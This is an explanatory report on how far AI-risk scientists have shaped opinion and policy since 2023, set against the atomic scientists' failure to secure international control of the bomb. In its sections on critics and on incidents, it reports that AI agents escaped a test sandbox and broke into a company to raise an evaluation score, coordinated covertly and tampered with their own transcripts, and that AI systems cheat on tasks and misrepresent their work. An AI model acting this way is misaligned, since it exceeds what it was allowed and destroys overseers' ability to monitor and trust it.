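# Scientists who warn about AI risk: influence on ideas and power over policy

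## What influence on ideas and power over policy mean

Since about 2023, some well-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly argued that more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Newspapers quote them and legislators ask them to testify, yet few of the restrictions they want have become binding. Explaining this requires distinguishing influence on ideas from power over policy, which people often treat as the same thing in ordinary speech.

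In this report, risk-focused scientists are researchers who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and who ask for precautionary policy, meaning rules that restrain an activity before anyone has proven it harmful. The most famous are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Another is Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The group also includes safety researchers inside AI companies and staff of nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, rejects their position, and some of its loudest supporters, such as Elon Musk, are not scientists.

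*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) sets out an unusually full list of what such scientists want. Its 25 authors include Russell, and *Science* published it in May 2024. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers would have to register key information about these models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside auditors would get access from the start of development, including to a model's inner workings. Developers would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, since a regulator would no longer have to show that a model is dangerous before acting. Governments would be ready to license the development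 of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) makes narrower proposals: tests for dangerous capabilities, mandatory external audits, and no deployment of models that pose extreme risks. A pause in training, which some of the same people have requested, goes further than either paper's proposals because it would apply to developers immediately, whatever their tests found.

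### Power and influence

Intellectual influence is the ability to change what others believe, discuss or treat as a problem. Policy power is the ability to make, block or enforce a decision that binds others. A scientist who persuades a senator that AI could escape human control has intellectual influence. The senator who then votes on a licensing bill has some policy power, and a committee chair who declines to schedule the vote may have more.

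Political scientists have not always distinguished influence from power. In his 1957 paper *The Concept of Power*, Robert Dahl used the two words interchangeably when convenient. He took both to rest on the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who directs the same traffic into a side street does have power over the drivers.

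Dahl then made the comparison into a quantity. Let p₁ be the probability that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes, and p₂ the probability that B acts in that way if A does not. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that means of intervening, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor asks politely and the chance doesn't change, M, the change in probability, is zero. If the professor threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. Nobody can rerun history to measure M for a group of scientists, but the formula shows that the relevant evidence is evidence of what a government or company would have done if the scientists had kept quiet.

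On this account, a researcher finds out who has power by looking at decisions and seeing whose wishes prevailed. Dahl did this for New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) that this method misses issues that never come to a decision. People can also use power to confine decision-making to "safe" issues, through the community's values, institutions and procedures. If no legislator ever introduces a bill to license AI models, a researcher who reads only the voting record will find no defeat for licensing and no exercise of power.

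Bachrach and Baratz also drew the line that Dahl had left undrawn. Power, for them, requires a conflict of values between two parties, and one of them must give way for fear of a sanction. Whoever changes another's course of action without any threat, open or tacit, has influence. By this test risk-focused scientists have very little power, almost by construction. They cannot fine a company or withhold a licence. Short of resigning from an employer who needs them, they have not much to threaten anyone with. (Bachrach and Baratz kept a further word, "authority", for compliance that rests on reasons the complier accepts, so that a minister whom Bengio convinces by argument has strictly speaking deferred to his authority. Intellectual influence as defined above takes in both cases, since no sanction stands behind either.)

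In the 1970s, the social theorist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective power may leave no conflict to observe, because those who hold it have already shaped what other people perceive and want. If Lukes is right, influence on ideas is itself a form of power. Scientists who teach a population to fear advanced AI, or executives who teach it to regard an AI race as inevitable, have affected what voters will demand well before any vote. The idea is hard to apply. Lukes was chiefly interested in power *over* people, which works against their interests, so anyone who uses his account has to say what those interests are independently of what people say they want. A risk-focused scientist will answer that everyone has an interest in survival, while an opponent will answer that exaggerated fear deprives people of medicines AI might have found, and observing how people behave does not settle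 the disagreement.

Influence and power are still worth distinguishing. If every change of belief counts as power, the puzzle about the scientists disappears by definition, and so does the distinction between a legislator coming to share all of Hinton's fears and a company having to change a training run. The evidence also differs, since influence appears in surveys and speeches, and power in statutes, vetoes and fines. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that the boundary is often blurred and that each can generate the other. Senator Joseph McCarthy turned public fear about national security into an ability to threaten colleagues and officials, and lost it when the fear subsided. But they observed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had considerable power over Americans and little or no influence with them. Risk-focused scientists seem to be the opposite case, with considerable influence and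 little or no power.

### From a belief to a rule

Agenda-setting means getting decision-makers to treat a matter as one they must address. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, described it in terms of three largely independent streams. In the stream of problems, officials come to see a condition as needing action. In the stream of proposals, specialists develop and revise solutions, often for years before anyone in office wants one. The stream of politics consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Scientists can do a good deal to get problems recognised and proposals prepared, but they have much less influence over politics. Ministers may accept a warning before anyone has drafted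 a bill, or a good bill may be ready only after the mood has changed.

Even when a policy window is open, a proposal must get past its veto points, the stages at which one person or body can stop it. An American federal bill must get through committees, two chambers and the president's signature, and can then be challenged in court. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages. If, for illustration, a bill had an independent 70 per cent chance of passing each of five stages, its chance of passing all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

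This burden falls on the side that wants the law to change. *Structure of Policy Conflict* (2006), a study of a random sample of Washington policy disputes, found that in the vast majority one side proposed a change and another defended the status quo. Risk-focused scientists are the side proposing a change, because AI development continues unless somebody passes a rule against it. This is true even though wanting to slow a technology down sounds conservative.

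### A scale with five steps

The five-step scale below is this report's own, not an established measure in political science. It rates individual demands, not people or whole documents.

| Step | What has to happen | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | The public and decision-makers notice the warning | Press coverage, hearings |
| 2. Framing of the problem | Officials describe the matter in the scientists' terms | Speeches, summit agendas |
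| 3. Wording in a proposal | Someone entitled to propose a rule writes the demand into it | Bills, draft regulations |
| 4. Binding rule | A body with legal authority adopts the rule | Statutes, regulations in force |
| 5. Enforcement | Someone checks compliance and penalises breaches | Inspections, fines, halted releases |

Attention and framing are evidence of intellectual influence, while binding rules and enforcement are evidence of policy power. Wording in a proposal falls between the two, because a legislator who borrows a scientist's language can later drop it. A company's voluntary pledge does not reach step 4, however exact its terms, because nobody outside the company can force it to comply. The steps can also occur out of order, as when a regulator adopts a technical rule that the public never hears about.

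A high place on the scale does not by itself prove that scientists had power. Lawmakers may have wanted the rule anyway, in which case Dahl's M is close to zero. Or the scientists may have asked only for what they expected lawmakers to accept. Bachrach and Baratz adopted the term "rule of anticipated reactions" for this second possibility. Their example was a president who appears to command Congress but sends it only the bills it will like.

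### The pause letter of March 2023

The best-known demand is a convenient test of the scale. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter's other demands on governments included new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

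By 29 March, Fortune (2023) had reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Bengio and Russell also signed. According to The Decoder, so did three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind. A day later, Fortune (2023) noted that nobody from OpenAI was on the list, although the organisers were still vetting signatures. The total eventually passed 31,000, but it is poor evidence of what AI scientists thought because the institute invited any reader of its website to sign.

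The companies kept developing AI. Within days, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. In May, Google (2023) launched a new model, PaLM 2, and announced that it was still training a next-generation model, Gemini. In September, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in the AI developer Anthropic. This was one of several moves that led Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) to liken the supposed pause to a starting gun.

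OpenAI came nearest to doing what the signatories wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023). By Dahl's test, this probably was not compliance, because Altman gave no sign that the letter had changed the company's plans. He was correcting an assumption in an earlier draft of the letter that GPT-5 was under way. He also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues. The signatories had asked for a pause that others could verify, but no one outside the company could check Altman's account.

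On the scale, the demand for a pause plainly reached attention and got some way into framing. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the organisers didn't get their pause but helped to make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and the British government was by then preparing a summit specifically on frontier AI. It is harder to say how much of that the letter caused, because ChatGPT had already made AI a common topic of conversation some months earlier, and the strongest claims for the letter's effect come from its organisers. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk and pointed to congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Neither Axios nor the institute named a government that had drafted a moratorium,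 so the demand for a pause seems to have stopped at step 2.

The accompanying demands for oversight did somewhat better, since European lawmakers at least had a draft under consideration. But none became a binding rule in the West within the six months. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained in the institute's review that "No new laws have passed." By then China required approval for chatbots. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that this proved governments can slow releases if they want to, though he did not claim that the letter had led to China's requirement. In the United States, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the companies, which Aguirre called "not nearly up to the task".

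Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models beyond GPT-4, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of an AI company, argued to Axios that the people behind the letter had lost credibility through it with developers, whose cooperation they needed. Later statements and letters have drawn more signatures, and some have contained stronger demands.

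### Neither ignored nor refuted

The warnings have often reached step 2 but seldom step 4, and this gap needs explaining. Scientists who are ignored altogether face a different problem. Russell used to joke that humanity had answered an email announcing the arrival of superior aliens with an out-of-office reply. Six months after the letter, he said in the institute's review that people and governments had come back to the office and read the email. Reading it did not commit them to act. Scientists whom nobody hears need publicity, but those in Russell's position already have it, so more of it may do little to get a bill past a hostile committee chair.

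The gap does not show that the scientists are wrong either, because legislators can reject a true warning or act on a mistaken one. In 2023 some critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. Whether laboratories stopped work has no bearing on whether that criticism was sound. Developers have since trained models well beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe. This is evidence against anyone who expected immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against people who warned of a risk and wanted safeguards before the evidence was in.

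## How far the warnings have changed minds

Scientists who warn about AI risk have changed minds, though researchers, voters and politicians have shifted by different amounts, and perhaps for different reasons. The size of the shift also depends on which opinion is measured. Someone may agree that AI could cause a catastrophe without supporting any particular rule to prevent it, or may support the rule and still care more about housing prices. Open letters and polls often fail to separate these opinions.

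### Four public statements

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from AI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not. The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, so its list is better evidence than the pause letter's, which used open sign-up. But the statement contains no rule, so a chief executive could sign it and then start training a larger model without breaking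 any promise.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on launch day, and the count on the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later passed 71,000. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate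 safety measures. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus or the public had agreed, so a legislature would have had to settle this before adopting it.

By 2026 people inside the AI companies were also issuing warnings. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. A day later, the count was higher in Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Of the signatories on the launch-day list, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted online as *Pacing the Frontier*.

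The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. In their letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they explain that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, and they did not all agree with one another.

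On 28 September Hinton and Bengio published a paper with senior people from the industry they had been warning about. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. These three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

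An intelligence explosion here means an acceleration in which AI systems improve AI and years of progress take months or less. Much depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. More efficient software lets the same computing power run more automated researchers, which then produce the next improvement.

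- If r < 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If r = 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate.
- If r > 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

The paper takes central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. But other constraints may well slow it, since experiments need computing power, training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The paper calls the evidence preliminary, and Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the researchers regard an explosion as far from certain.

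They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. Governments could require companies to report key indicators and could place independent auditors inside them. They mostly use the words "should consider" for firmer measures, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI, the research group where Alan Chan works, lists "a speed limit on capabilities growth" without that qualification in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

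Between 2023 and 2026, senior people in AI companies went from endorsing a sentence about extinction to discussing auditors and limits under their own names. This is a real shift in opinion among people who know the technology well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki had also written in a blog post that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But the most prominent supporters of the prohibition and the pause, which would bind developers soonest, have been outside the companies.

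### What surveys of experts add

Even tens of thousands of signatures on an open letter cannot show what share of a profession agrees with it, because nobody counts the people who read it and declined to sign. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It reports a late-2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In the same survey, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The question described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

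No aviation regulator would accept a 5% chance of a crash. But a researcher who answers 5% still expects humanity to survive, and evidently many who took an intelligence explosion seriously did not expect it to end in extinction. Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The answers also predate almost everything in the September 2026 paper's account of automated research, so they are a baseline for measuring change but weak evidence of what the profession thinks now.

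Experts have sometimes agreed on how laboratories should respond to AI risks, as well as on the risks themselves. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers to halt work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites an earlier survey of 51 experts. Of these, 98% at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should test their models for such capabilities, and 93% that laboratories should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The sample is small, and the second statement doesn't specify who decides which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous, so a company and a regulator could both agree with it but disagree about whether to pause work on a particular model.

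### The public is worried, but not only about this

The American public is more worried about AI than AI experts are, so it isn't simply following them. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, both surveyed in 2024. It found that 51% of the adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The question covers every kind of concern, from faked photographs to extinction, so the result doesn't show that half of Americans share Hinton's fears.

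The Future of Life Institute's national poll of October 2025 came closer to the scientists' demands. Hardin reports that 73% of Americans supported robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who have no opinion or want light regulation also fall outside the 5%. The institute has a cause to promote, though its poll questions may still have been fair.

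Later figures are consistent with this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said after the November 2026 American elections that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if these slowed development. He added that 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Wiblin names no pollster and wants strict rules himself, which are reasons for some caution about the exact numbers. The first question at least mentions a drawback of the rules, unlike many poll questions, though respondents may not expect it to affect them.

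Wiblin himself says that AI was not one of the top three issues in the election, and he guessed that it ranked fourth or fifth among the causes of the voters' backlash. Politicians can quite safely ignore a large majority if few of its members will vote on the issue.

### What politicians heard in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced that he had resigned and given up his equity. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That is at least double the median in the 2023 survey. It is still milder than what readers might infer from Coxon's sentence, because it implies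 that humanity is more likely than not to survive and it covers several more years. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, said that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Republican leaders gave no sign of hurrying. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Yet the same legislator supported a select committee on AI, mainly because it would spare other members' staff from learning the subject. A vote for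 that committee would therefore be weak evidence that a member believed the warnings of extinction.

Hinton privately briefed members of Congress about a week later. When asked how long they had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit, which took the remark from NBC News. He told reporters afterwards that AI was already designing better AI and that "We need to slow down." The briefing was probably the private bipartisan session that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged for 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) had listed Hinton, Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers, and nobody from the AI companies. Hinton had lawmakers' direct attention, but it is hard to tell whether he changed anyone's mind, since senators who attend an optional briefing on a danger may well believe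 in the danger already.

### The scientists who disagree

LeCun argues that learning mainly by predicting text does not give a language model a cat's grasp of the physical world or the ability to plan reliably, and that making the model bigger will not help. He thinks human-level AI would need a different design, and that nobody can write sensible safety rules for a machine that nobody has designed, just as nobody could have regulated jet airliners in 1925. Once the design exists, he says, engineers can build goals and limits into the machine. He also holds that intelligence alone does not make a machine want to dominate, and that rules written in fear would protect large companies from competitors who publish their models openly.

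Later results have weakened LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. These are digital tasks with clear measures of success, and some of the figures come from companies that sell AI, but they are still hard to reconcile with his claim. LeCun can fairly reply that developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which goes beyond predicting text. The results do not address his doubts about AI and the physical world.

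His argument about domination may be correct without being very reassuring. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents pursued an ordinary goal by means that nobody had authorised, which required no ambition to rule anybody.

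Gary Marcus thinks as poorly of language models as LeCun does but draws a different conclusion about policy. He has argued for years that they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data and that more data does not fix the problem. He signed the pause letter and in May 2023 urged the Senate to create an agency for AI, because an unreliable system in wide use can do a lot of harm. Chan and colleagues concede part of his case, acknowledging that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. But such faults have not kept AI out of serious research.

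*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes perhaps the best case against the policies that risk-focused scientists favour. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and organisations then have to change their habits, staff and legal arrangements before they benefit. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on the access people give it and which people can limit with audits, monitoring and other familiar security methods. Because nobody knows which forecast is right, they prefer measures that help either way, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which Bengio and Hinton also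 want. They oppose restrictions on who may build advanced AI because, they argue, these would concentrate it in a few hands and make society more fragile.

Some evidence against slow adoption comes from Anthropic, which reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But AI companies are the most likely to adopt AI quickly, and hospitals may take far longer. Chan and colleagues themselves grant that even superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

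The Hugging Face incident is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the familiar security methods failed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people discovered the failure, investigated it and can now repair the weakness, as they do after an air crash. The two camps disagree about whether failures will stay small and visible enough to learn from as systems get more capable.

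### How much of the change is the scientists' doing

Majorities were already worried about AI before several of the warnings that might seem to explain their worry. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, it cited a poll in its press release in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The institute's finding of 73% support for robust regulation dates from nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have created that majority. It may have made the issue a higher priority for people who already supported regulation.

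The largest known jump in public concern about AI came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%, according to Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). In those months ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared, so either the new products or the scientists' warnings could explain the rise. A year later the figure was 51%, although scientists had continued to warn about AI. Even if the earlier warnings raised public concern, the later ones seem to have had little effect, at least on this broad question.

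Incidents seem to have influenced people in power more than warnings have. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first that he had experienced "viscerally", and he later said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development, as Axios reported. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the behaviour of recent models a "warning shot". Wiblin thinks that the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. OpenAI had disclosed the breach seven weeks before Congress became alarmed, which suggests that the resignation contributed, though it might not have had the same effect without the breach.

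The state lawmakers' wording is also good evidence that the warnings influenced how they framed the issue, though some of the credit belongs to company staff rather than to professors. The lawmakers wrote of coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier", the phrase that the companies' employees had used in July, and of "alignment", a term that safety researchers brought into general use. Without years of argument about loss of control, legislators might have treated the break-in as ordinary computer crime.

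Worries about jobs and data centres make it hard to tell from polls how far warnings of extinction have changed minds. A welder who fears for his wages and a family whose electricity bill has gone up near a new data centre may both tell a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly. Hinton also warns about jobs, so even a respondent who quotes him may not be thinking of extinction.

A survey experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to read a scientist's warning, a report of an incident, both, or, as a control group, neither. Other groups could read about layoffs or data centres. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of the control group favours a licensing law, compared with 53% of those who read the warning, 56% of those who read about the incident, and 65% of those who read both. Separately, the two texts add 3 and 6 points, but together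 they add 15. The extra 6 points come from the combination, so they can't be attributed to scientists or to incidents alone. Researchers would also have to ask what respondents would give up for the law, because people can favour a law without making it a priority.

Outside the laboratory, repeated interviews with the same people would show whether opinion moved after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026, or after Coxon's post. Concern should be higher where companies are building data centres if the data centres drive it, and higher among workers whose tasks AI can already perform if worries about jobs do. Dated drafts and staff memos would be the best evidence about politicians, because they show whether a legislator was working on a bill before a scientist called or an agent escaped.

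## The claim that only decision-makers decide, tested on the atomic scientists

One argument from the history of the atomic bomb is that scientists who warn about AI risk will not get the rules they want, however many minds they change. The physicists behind the bomb were among the most admired people of their time. Several foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had exploded a bomb, and some warned heads of government in person. But they failed both to stop the United States from bombing Japanese cities and to get the international control of atomic energy that they thought would prevent the race.

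The analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a severe conclusion from this in their study *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. Their reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. The atomic scientists had prestige, access to decision-makers, relevant expertise and good arguments.
2. Decision-makers nevertheless ignored them on how to use the bomb and how to control it afterwards.
3. Advisers who understand how an institution works have better chances, but they still depend on the judgment of whoever holds power, and that judgment can be capricious.
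4. What was true of these scientists is true of advisers in general.
5. So anyone who wants to affect a decision reliably must be the person who makes it.

The conclusion does not follow without step 4, which Burja and Lerangis leave implicit. The strength of the claim also depends on what "reliably" means. If it means "without fail", the conclusion is close to a truism, because a decision-maker can always overrule an adviser. If it means "often enough to be worth the effort", the claim is bold. Suppose an adviser raises the chance of some decision from 10% to 40%. The adviser will still lose more often than not, but Dahl's M is 0.3, which is a large effect for somebody without a vote.

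### Bohr's two meetings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating international control. According to *The atomic bomb* (2017), he reasoned that nobody could suppress knowledge of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that gives the bomb its energy, so the Allies would do better to share what they knew and seek an enforceable agreement. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

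Churchill refused outright. According to Burja and Lerangis, Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets and was optimistic that Churchill would change his mind. The next month the two leaders met at Roosevelt's estate in Hyde Park, New York, and drew up a short secret agreement. In its first clause, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), they rejected the idea of telling the world about the project with a view to international control. In the third, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

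Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. The Hyde Park text makes this hard to accept, unless Roosevelt changed his mind within weeks. Bohr probably mistook a polite hearing for agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe mention that Roosevelt had a reputation for never disagreeing with people to their faces and for raising his objections later with confidants. He seems to have done something similar when Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice in contact with Bohr, came to him worried about what would happen to the project after the war. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, noted that the president had "apparently professed ignorance" of what Frankfurter was talking about.

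Vannevar Bush, who wrote that memo, was the engineer in charge of American wartime research. He and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, did not share Churchill's suspicion of Bohr. Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) reports that both men saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. But Churchill did have an argument against telling Stalin. According to Hillsdale College, he thought Stalin could easily have thanked the Americans for the news and asked to send over an expert.

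### Szilard, Franck and the Interim Committee

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried several times to reach the president. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on the long-range consequences of the bomb, and Albert Einstein asked Roosevelt to see him. Roosevelt died in April before they could meet. Szilard then sought a White House meeting through old associates of the new president, Harry Truman, but Truman referred him to James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state.

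In Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Lerangis describes Szilard's visit to Byrnes's home in South Carolina. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote afterwards that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him. By Szilard's account, which Ord quotes, Byrnes said that the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

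That May Szilard also went to see J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and tried to convince him that the United States should not bomb Japanese cities. Oppenheimer disagreed, and his opinion counted for more than Szilard's because he belonged to the four-man scientific panel of the Interim Committee, which was advising Truman on the use of the bomb. The panel's other members were Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

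On 1 June, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a target of military significance. Compton briefed the staff of the project's Chicago laboratory the next day. His briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A committee of seven scientists there, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 11 June.

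*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the bomb could not stay an American secret for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the physics. It predicted an arms race once the United States revealed the bomb, unless there was effective international control. It therefore recommended a demonstration of the bomb instead of a surprise attack, and urged the government to treat the bomb's use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency". Vaynman (2005) thought this plea was still unanswered.

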